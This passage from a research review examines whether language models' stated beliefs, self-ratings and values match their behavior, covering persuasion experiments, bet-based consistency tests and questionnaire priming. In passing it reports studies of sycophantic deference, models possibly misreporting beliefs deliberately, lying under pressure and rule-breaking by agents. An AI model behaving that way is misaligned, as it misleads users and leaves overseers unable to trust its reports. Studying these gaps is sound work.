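Jeong and colleagues also stated agents' beliefs directly in the prompt, to separate the effect of a belief from the effect of persuasion. Agents told that they believed a claim ran 27 percent fewer searches and visited 17 percent fewer pages than agents told to stay neutral. Agents told that they disbelieved the claim behaved much like the neutral ones.

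The prompt states a belief, then tells the agent to act consistently with it and let it influence what the agent judges to be reasonable. The result is therefore partly a test of following instructions. But instruction-following can't be the whole explanation, because the disbelief prompt contains the same instruction and had almost no effect.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Agents given the neutral prompt searched far more than agents given no added text (4.3 searches compared with 2.5). Agents told to believe the claim ran 3.2 searches, fewer than the neutral agents but more than those with no added text, so it would be just as accurate to report that stating a belief increased searching by 27 percent over no added text.

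The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In the first, from February 2026, the researchers compared agents that changed their stance with agents that didn't, and found only weak and inconsistent effects of persuasion. They concluded that a belief affects behavior when it is part of the agent's initial context, but that agreement alone has little effect. In a later version, they mainly compare all the runs with persuasive text to the runs with neutral text, and report that unrelated persuasion can change how an agent works. Both conclusions can hold. The first comparison shows that a stated change of stance doesn't reliably predict behavior, while the later one tests whether a persuasive message affects behavior by any route.

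Even the first comparison is a limited test of ratings, because the number of pages an agent opens is unrelated to whether social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. An agent that fully accepted the claim would have no reason to research an unrelated topic differently, so the lack of a difference is not evidence that agents merely complied. Distinguishing compliance from acceptance requires a task in which the claim matters, like those of Geng and colleagues.

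### Stated probabilities and bets

Opinions on public policy rarely imply one correct action, which is why the border task is hard to interpret. Probabilities are more exact. If a model gives an event a 60 percent chance, decision theory specifies which bets it should accept. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. With a probability *p*, the expected gain is

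*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1 / (*r* + 1). For *r* = 2, the threshold is 33.3 percent. A model that states 60 percent should expect to gain 0.8 points, and if it turns the bet down, its choice doesn't fit its stated probability (unless it is averse to risk).

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this reasoning to nine models, including GPT-5.6. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per domain. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and on a Likert scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these came in four sets of three, where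 the answers within each set should match. In each set, one question stated the probability above which the model should act, another stated how bad each of the two possible errors would be, and the third offered a bet.

The analysis assumes that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For decision *j*, the chance that the model acts is

logit Pr(act) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*),

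where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z* / (1 − *z*), and *β*ⱼ must be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −*α*ⱼ / *β*ⱼ. This gives the threshold that the model actually uses, which the researchers compare with the one in the instructions.

The researchers then estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A single stated probability provided more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models still tended to act more often as *z* rose, but their thresholds for acting depended on the wording and were often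 higher when the decision was a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers checked for them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses to decide. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout clinical evidence about patients and asked for a probability and a decision (diagnose, rule out or defer) in separate contexts, so that neither answer could affect the other. A model might give many patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease. If the ones it diagnoses have the disease more often than the ones it clears, its decisions use information that its stated probability leaves out.

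In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's decision added some information about who was ill beyond its stated probability. The effect was modest for most models. Adding the decision improved predictions of who was ill by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. The researchers also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one, and the results for the other six were inconclusive. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass.

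### From levels to changes

These results show a considerably closer match between stated views and behavior than the persuasion studies do. But they mostly concern levels rather than changes, because nobody argued with the models between answers.

One experiment by Smolin and Wilder comes closer to testing changes. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability in several separate continuations of each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probability for a case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. Stated probabilities also predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning than when they came from different attempts at the same case. So when a model's own reasoning changes its stated probability, its decisions tend to change too. This has not been tested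 for reasons that come from a persuader.

Other work suggests that the link weakens when a model must carry out a sequence of actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked agents' beliefs about the world and their preferences among moves as they reasoned through simple grid worlds described in text. Agents reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred move. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often fail to act well on accurate beliefs, even ones they have just stated. Some mismatches between ratings and actions may therefore reflect poor planning rather than a false report of agreement.

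A persuasion study could use bets when the claim can be checked. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true before the argument and 60 percent after it. If the model acts on these probabilities, it should refuse a bet on the claim that pays two to one before the argument and accept it afterwards, because the bet is worth taking only when the probability is above 33.3 percent. A bet that pays nine to one would not detect the change, since its threshold is 10 percent and the model should accept it both times. Offering bets at several odds would show roughly how far the probability behind the model's choices had moved, and whether it had moved as far as the stated one.

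## Keeping the rating out of view when behavior is measured

If a model rates its agreement with a claim as 4 and later in the same conversation picks a tool that fits the rating, both may reflect the same view. But the rating is also in the model's context and may have led it to pick a matching tool. In that case, the researchers created the consistency by asking for the rating first.

Models tend to stand by answers they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then passed on advice from a second, fictitious model and let Gemma change its answer. They either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't see the first one,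 and 13.1 percent when it could. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer.

That experiment used the same question twice. Choosing a tool is a different task from rating a claim, so a visible rating might affect the choice less, or differently. Kocielnik and colleagues tested how a questionnaire affects later behavior, using four tasks and 11 models.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

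Each model answered a questionnaire and did a task, either in one shared conversation or in two separate ones.

| Task | What the model does | Policies named in the specific questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Flips up to 32 cards in each of 20 rounds; cards earn points, but a loss card wipes out the round's gains and adds a penalty | Loss-averse, or gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers again after the user suggests the opposite | Independent judgment, or deferring to the user when uncertain |
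| Honesty | Answers 30 knowledge questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again | Calibrated confidence, or keeping confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Sorts words such as "peace" and "hostile" under labels such as Black and White | Unbiased, or fast and intuitive |

One questionnaire was a standard personality inventory of 44 items, such as whether the model sees itself as talkative. The other followed the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's actions depend on their intentions, and that their intentions depend on their attitudes, the social expectations they feel and their sense of control. Its items named the task and one policy, as in "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently". Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to act consistently.

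The researchers ran every model under both policies with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, for 54 runs per task. For the specific items, they correlated the ratings with how closely the behavior followed the named policy.

In a shared conversation, the specific items had a mean correlation with behavior of 0.40 on risk, sycophancy and honesty, close to the human figures for intentions. The best personality trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Unreliable answers probably don't explain the weak correlations for traits, because when the models had personas, the personality scales were about as internally consistent as they are in people. The correlation for the specific items also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over all four tasks.

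### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

The first two columns of numbers below show how the specific ratings correlated with behavior. The last two show whether the ratings and the behavior were reproducible between the shared and separate conversations.

| Task | Ratings and behavior, shared conversation | Ratings and behavior, separate conversations | Reproducibility of ratings | Reproducibility of behavior |
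|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between ratings and behavior disappeared in separate conversations, mainly because the models behaved differently. They rated their intentions fairly similarly in both settings, but Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever deferred to the user in some shared conversations and deferred at high rates in separate ones. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the four tasks when the conversations were separate.

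The average levels of behavior show how much the questionnaire mattered:

| Questionnaire in the conversation | Answers changed to match the user | Cards flipped per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Personality | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgment / loss-averse | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain / gain-seeking | 43% | 18.9 |

Models that had just rated a policy of deferring deferred less than models given no questionnaire. Even the personality inventory, which mentions neither card games nor moral dilemmas, cut deference by more than two thirds. So a rating taken before a behavioral task can change the behavior without being related to the task.

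### A common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues consider two explanations for a link between ratings and behavior. One is that training is a common cause, shaping both what the model says about itself and what it does. The link should then survive when the questionnaire moves to another conversation, and the model should behave much the same with or without it. The other is priming, in which having the questionnaire in the context changes the behavior. If so, moving the questionnaire to another conversation should remove the link and change the behavior.

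The sycophancy results fit priming. The implicit bias results fit a common cause, because the models sorted words in almost the same way in both settings. The honesty results fall somewhere between the two, and the risk correlations are too weak to support much of a conclusion.

The researchers also measured, in standard deviations, how far switching between the two policies moved attitude ratings and behavior. The switch moved ratings by 0.92 and behavior by 7.50 for sycophancy, and ratings by 2.98 and behavior by 0.73 for implicit bias. Ranking the tasks by the ratio of these two figures gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the correlation in separate conversations. This supports the explanation, but with only four tasks, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

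The sycophancy result is evidence that the questionnaire primed the models, but less clearly that the rating did. The researchers compared pairs of runs with the same model and settings but opposite policies. If the ratings drove the behavior, pairs with a larger difference in ratings should also have had a larger difference in deference, but the correlation between the two differences was −0.02. The wording of the policy seems to have changed the behavior, whatever rating the model gave. For risk, the same correlation was 0.46, so the size of the rating difference did matter there.

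The scoring alone could produce the negative correlation for implicit bias, though Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to disavow bias while leaving stereotyped associations in place. The sorting hardly changed with the policy, so the same stereotyped sorting would score low for following an unbiased policy and high for following an intuitive one. If models rate the unbiased policy higher, as one would expect, high ratings will go with low scores. When the researchers compared matched runs using the raw measure of bias, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). Honesty may have a related problem, because its two policies aren't opposites, and the researchers call its status as a common-cause case provisional.

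They also tried to restore the link between ratings and behavior by giving models personas. Changing the temperature or random seed doesn't give a model an identity that lasts from one conversation to the next, so the earlier test may have been too hard. They used 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a TV set designer. Ratings became more reproducible between the two settings, with the correlation for intentions rising from 0.53 to 0.67. But the link between ratings and behavior in separate conversations rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. No model that had lacked a clear link gained one. This is probably because the character descriptions give a model something stable to report about itself but contain little about whether to give way when a user disagrees.

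### The effect of the answer and of the question

A questionnaire adds both questions and answers to the context. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of the answer in 22 open models. Armstrong asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and wrote in either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply. The model then answered a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Switching only the written-in reply changed the probability that the model answered "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B.

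The direction of the effect varied with the model and the prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, a first "Yes" made a second one more likely for every pair of questions, but in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 it did so for only 12 percent of pairs. Logic can't explain this difference, because the models answered the same kinds of pairs, including some that call for opposite answers, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. For the second model, the figure rose from 12 to 81 percent when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

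If ratings work like these one-word answers, a visible rating could push behavior away from it as well as toward it. Researchers therefore can't assume that a visible rating only makes behavior match the rating more closely, or correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

Asking for a rating can itself affect a model. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with up to 27 billion parameters rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity after every turn of a conversation. They also tracked these states with probes that read the models' internal activations. Compared with the real next message in the conversation, the rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. These ratings concerned feelings instead of claims, but the result is a reason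 to keep both the question and the answer away from the behavioral task. Martorell and Bianchi kept both out of later turns by omitting them from the conversation.

### Why a fresh conversation is the wrong test for persuasion

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend taking ratings and measuring behavior in separate conversations when the goal is to predict how a model will behave in deployment. This is sensible for tendencies the model brings to every conversation, but it doesn't work for measuring the effects of persuasion, because a new conversation removes the arguments along with the rating.

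In a fresh conversation without the arguments, a model goes back to its original choices even if it had fully accepted the claim. A researcher who measured behavior only there might wrongly conclude that the model had merely complied.

The behavioral task therefore needs a context that contains the arguments but not the rating. With a model, researchers can create this context by copying the conversation before asking for the rating. They can't do this with people, who remember what they answered, as Kumaran and colleagues point out. Studies of people can only make the first rating less prominent. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants discussed feminism aloud with a language model. The study measured the main belief with one question instead of several, to avoid anchoring people to their first position, and added questions about social media and climate change as distractors.

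### Branching, step by step

Branching means copying a conversation at one point and asking for the rating in one copy and the behavior in another. A full study would go as follows:

1. Before any arguments, ask for the rating in one copy of the opening context and run the behavioral task in another. Keep both out of the conversation that follows.
2. Run the persuasive conversation with no rating questions or scores in it. In Bozdag and colleagues' algorithm, the persuadee receives its earlier scores, so this step would have to change.
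3. Save the exact text in the model's context at the end, including the system prompt.
4. Make two copies. Ask for the rating in one and give the behavioral task in the other, without mentioning either in the other's copy.
5. Repeat both measurements in new copies, perhaps 20 times each, because a single choice can be a matter of chance.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a conversation of the same length that contains no arguments about the claim.
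7. Pair the change in rating with the change in behavior for each claim.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence people's views on policy, has a suitable control for step 6. The control prompt restricted the chatbot to talking about travel, which matters because participants had just answered policy questions and might have brought them up.

Some studies already use parts of this procedure. Geng and colleagues define stances and actions as separate responses to the same accumulated context, and Huang, Kwak and An keep their belief checks out of later rounds. Researchers can also branch an old conversation if they have its complete logs and the same model. Huang, Zou and colleagues rebuilt the inputs to their private questions from saved logs, and all 8,840 they checked matched the originals exactly.

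If the model told the persuader "I now agree", that statement stays in both copies after the rating is removed, and it may influence behavior much as a visible rating would. Deleting the model's replies would make the persuader's next messages hard to follow, so a better check is a second version of the experiment in which the model reads the arguments without replying. If its behavior changes as much as it does in the conversation, its own statements of agreement probably aren't responsible for the change.

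Researchers can measure the effect of a visible rating by adding a copy in which the model gives its rating and then does the behavioral task with the rating in view. They can also follow Armstrong and write in the rating themselves, using 2 in one copy and 4 in another. Any difference in behavior must come from the number, because everything else is the same.

Branching doesn't separate acceptance from accommodation, because the responses in both copies, like private answers, still depend on the persuader's messages. Separating them requires the control in which a persuader presses for agreement without giving reasons.

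### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test one model on six claims. For each claim, they collect ratings in 20 copies and average them. In another 20 copies, the model chooses between a tool that fits the claim and one that doesn't. All the figures here are invented.

The average rating for the claim that body cameras should be optional rises from 2.0 to 4.2 after the arguments, and from 2.0 to 2.2 after a conversation about travel. The model picks the fitting tool in 3 of 20 copies at the start, in 14 after the arguments and in 4 after the travel conversation. Subtracting the change after the travel conversation from the change after the arguments gives a net change of 2.0 points in the rating and 10 of 20 copies in the choice of tool.

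| Claim (invented data) | Rating change: arguments / travel | Net rating change | Change in fitting choices, of 20: arguments / travel | Net change in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | +2.2 / +0.2 | +2.0 | +11 / +1 | +10 |
| Plastic bags | +2.4 / +0.4 | +2.0 | +2 / 0 | +2 |
| Remote work | +1.0 / 0.0 | +1.0 | +7 / +1 | +6 |
| School uniforms | +1.4 / +0.4 | +1.0 | +2 / +2 | 0 |
| City tolls | +0.2 / +0.2 | 0.0 | +1 / 0 | +1 |
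| Zoo funding | +0.6 / +0.6 | 0.0 | 0 / +1 | −1 |
| Average | +1.3 / +0.3 | +1.0 | +3.8 / +0.8 | +3.0 |

The averages show that the arguments moved both measures. To find out whether they moved together, let *x*ᵢ be the net rating change for claim *i* and *y*ᵢ the net change in choices, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*. The slope is

*b* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = 12 / 4 = 3.

Each additional point of rating increase therefore went with 3 more fitting choices out of 20, or 15 percentage points. The correlation is 0.64. On average, the model made 4.5 more fitting choices for the four claims whose ratings rose, and no more for the two whose ratings didn't.

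Researchers should report the slope and the correlation with a margin of error, along with the paired data. The margin should come from resampling the claims, because 20 copies of one conversation provide little evidence of how the model responds to other claims. Six claims are far too few. If the choice changes for body cameras and zoo funding had been swapped, the averages would be the same, but the correlation would be −0.53. With 50 claims, a correlation above about 0.28 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A study of several models should calculate these figures within each model before averaging them, so that differences in how models use the scale don't affect the result.

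Noise also limits how high the correlation can go. The reliability of a measure is the correlation one would expect between two full repetitions of it. If reliability is 0.9 for the rating changes and 0.5 for the choice changes, even a perfect underlying link would produce a correlation of only about √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. More copies per claim make the choice changes more reliable. Without an estimate of reliability, researchers could conclude that a model doesn't act on its ratings when the behavioral task is just noisy.

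If the same calculation gave a slope of 6 choices per point, instead of 3, for the copies with a visible rating, then half of the link an ordinary study would report would come from leaving the rating in view.

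## Whether ratings rank models correctly

Branching tests whether a rating and a choice change together within one model. Researchers also use ratings to compare models. If one model rates itself as more deferential than another, they may expect it to give way more often in an argument. Such comparisons are reliable only if the ratings rank the models in the same order as their behavior does. To test this, researchers correlate ratings with behavior across models, using one data point per model instead of one per claim.

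### A questionnaire written for language models

Earlier studies mostly gave models personality inventories written for people, and the scores predicted behavior poorly. The models' self-reports may have been inaccurate, or human categories such as extraversion may not describe how models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided human categories by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users' opinions.

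Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, always in a fresh conversation. In 240 of the items, the model rated a statement from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Factor analysis, which groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five scales:

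- responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing engagement;
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment;
- guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious;
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated;
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

To measure behavior, Contreras had each model answer 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 samples. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the full set, except that none judged models from its own developer. The people and the model judges scored each sample on all five scales.

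| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

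People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were barely related to either set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The 95 percent interval for the average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate correlation overall. The correlations for individual scales are much less certain because they are based on only 25 models.

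### Reliability and validity

The questionnaire is highly reliable by the usual internal checks. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15, so it ranks the 25 models in nearly the same order every time. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items within a scale are with each other, was at least 0.93 on every scale, where 0.70 is the usual minimum. On most scales, however, the models' ranking has little relation to how they behave.

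The models' order also depends on the question format. Contreras compared how the models ranked on the rated statements with how they ranked on the 60 situations about the same topics, and found the rankings unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). So a high score for caution on the statements doesn't even predict that a model will say it would choose the cautious option in a described situation.

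The failure on guardedness is the most informative, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges'. But most of the 20 prompts gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings was 0.35 (*p* = 0.08). On the four meant to bring out responsiveness, it was −0.42. Both correlations are uncertain because each is based on only six to nine ratings per model. A study with more prompts about risky requests might find that models rank themselves on caution better than chance.

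The deference ratings gave little basis for ranking the models because they varied so little. Every model's average score was between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale, at the disagreement end.

Scoring errors can also produce a false correlation. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras reported a positive correlation for guardedness without reverse-scoring the items that ran opposite to the rest of their scale. The correlation disappeared when the scoring was corrected.

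### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Verbosity had the highest correlation with people's ratings, even though those ratings were among the least reliable. Because noise puts a ceiling on the correlation, the true link may be stronger than 0.40. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by that ceiling:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ),

where *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures.

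To estimate the reliability of people's ratings, Contreras split each model's ratings randomly into two halves and correlated the halves across the 25 models. Each half is noisier than the full set, so Contreras adjusted the correlation between halves, *h*, to 2*h* / (1 + *h*). For verbosity, this gave a reliability of 0.31, from an *h* of about 0.18. The reliability of the self-reports was 0.994. The ceiling on the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings is therefore √(0.994 × 0.31), or 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.71.

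The corrected correlation of 0.71 is too uncertain to establish that self-reported verbosity is a good guide to how verbose people find a model. The correction magnifies the uncertainty as well as the estimate. The 95 percent interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The reliability is also an estimate. If it were 0.50 instead of 0.31, the corrected correlation would be 0.57. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

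The verbosity result has some other support. In 13 of the 20 prompts, the models that rated themselves more verbose also tended to get higher ratings from people. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), but it was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered further help (0.35). The scale seems to measure unrequested extras more than length.

For guardedness, the same correction changes −0.14 to −0.18, so noisy ratings can't explain why self-reports failed there.

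### When model judges agree with self-reports

Models' ratings of their own responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. One possible reason for the difference is that the judges and the models rating themselves learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model might then rate itself as having those qualities, and a judge might rate its answers as showing them when people wouldn't. Adding more judges wouldn't expose a bias they all shared, and high agreement among them could make the result look more reliable.

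Contreras checked whether the judges were simply rewarding length, formatting or exclamation marks. The link between the judges' ratings and self-reports remained after adjusting for all three. When rating verbosity, though, the judges relied heavily on length. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

The evidence for a shared bias on responsiveness is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but Contreras ran the test on one of the five scales without adjusting for that. The judges also scored 100 samples per model, while people scored an average of 12, so noise lowers the correlation with people's ratings more than the correlation with the judges' ratings.

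Another test avoids this difficulty. It checks whether a single quality could explain all three scores. Suppose that quality correlates with the self-reports at *a*, with people's ratings at *b* and with the judges' at *c*. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings is then *ab*. The product of the other two correlations is *ac* × *bc*, or *abc*², which can't be larger than *ab*. Noise in people's ratings lowers *b*, which reduces *ab* and *abc*² by the same proportion. Here the product is about 0.31 and the observed correlation is 0.18, so the three scores don't fit a single shared quality. But the 95 percent interval for the shortfall includes zero, so chance could have produced it.

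### Self-ratings and advice

One objection to questionnaires is that their statements are too general to predict what a model does in a particular situation. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tied statements to situations much more closely. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do this. From 155 such statements they built 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked that each situation tested its statement, and ten others chose which option was better.

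The researchers had 25 models rate the statements from 1 to 7 and collected 20 pieces of advice from each model on every situation. A judge model only had to identify which of the two options each piece of advice recommended, which is a safer use of a judge than rating responsiveness. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on all 100 pieces of advice they checked.

Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in situations where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. The researchers excluded clearer cases from this comparison because a model might follow the obvious norm in them whatever its general tendency. In one excluded case, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland without having checked work commitments or savings. All ten people said to wait, and Grok 4 said to book.

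This contrast is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it looks, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of impulsive advice. The rate depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive options. It is fairer to test whether self-ratings rank the models correctly, but Taubenfeld and colleagues report that the ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably predict more of the matching advice, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

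The models may also have differed too little for ratings to rank them correctly. Even where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83 percent of the time.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Differences between models are even smaller in *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models and 47 people on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement, benevolence and power. Models and people stated their values in a standard 40-item questionnaire. They also chose among four actions, each expressing a different value, in situations drawn from 3,000 Reddit posts. In one post, a mother learns that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit their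 agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Across the ten values, stated ratings and actual choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These correlations measure whether the values rated highest are also the ones chosen most. With ten data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so neither is significant. The gap between the models' ratings and choices is also no larger than one would expect from people.

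The study can't show whether questionnaires rank models correctly, because the models all made nearly the same choices. Correlations between pairs of models' choices were 0.99 to 1.00, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people. The average person's pattern also correlated at 0.99 with the models', which suggests that the choices depended largely on how sensible each option was. If the actions written to express power usually sound like bad advice, few models will pick them, however they rate power on the questionnaire.

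The models could probably tell which action expressed which value. When Huang, Qin and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that fitted it, those four chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), a second value study, shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. The researchers asked models about 56 values in 132 combinations of country and topic, then had them choose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in only 15 percent of cases, but its F1 score, the study's main measure of alignment, was just 0.56 out of a possible 1. The F1 score gives extra weight to the rarer cases in which a model disagrees with a value.

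### How the situation is built

A model's concrete choice may not match its general statement because of the details of the situation. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) used 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each, changing one detail at a time. It measured deviation as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices followed it. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases of the general question and follows it in half of the concrete situations, the deviation is 0.4.

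One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching situation, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves, which kills one other person in one version and two in another. A model that accepts the general principle but won't kill two people to save five hasn't contradicted itself, because the general question was about one life.

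Other pairs match even less well. One pairs a question about whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner with a scenario in which the model plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica and Flora. The answer to the question is a belief about people in general, but the choice depends on what Peter wants and perhaps on the exact salaries. In the pair on gender stereotypes, the model must fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

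These details affect comparisons between models too. The average deviations were:

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini look equally consistent overall. Gu and colleagues would have found GPT-4.1 more consistent if they had used only the moral questions, and Gemini more consistent if they had used only the questions about risk or reciprocity. A study that ranks models therefore needs many situations of each type and should show the results for each type separately.

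### Descriptions of assistants in general

If models lack information about their own tendencies, better questions won't help much. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have this information, using 12 models and nine evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. In the sycophancy test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when challenged in each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and compared its predictions with several alternatives.

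| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
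| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers after seeing the items matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 for other models, 0.27 for its own). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' answers mostly describe how AI assistants in general behave, probably based on text about them in the training data. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior.

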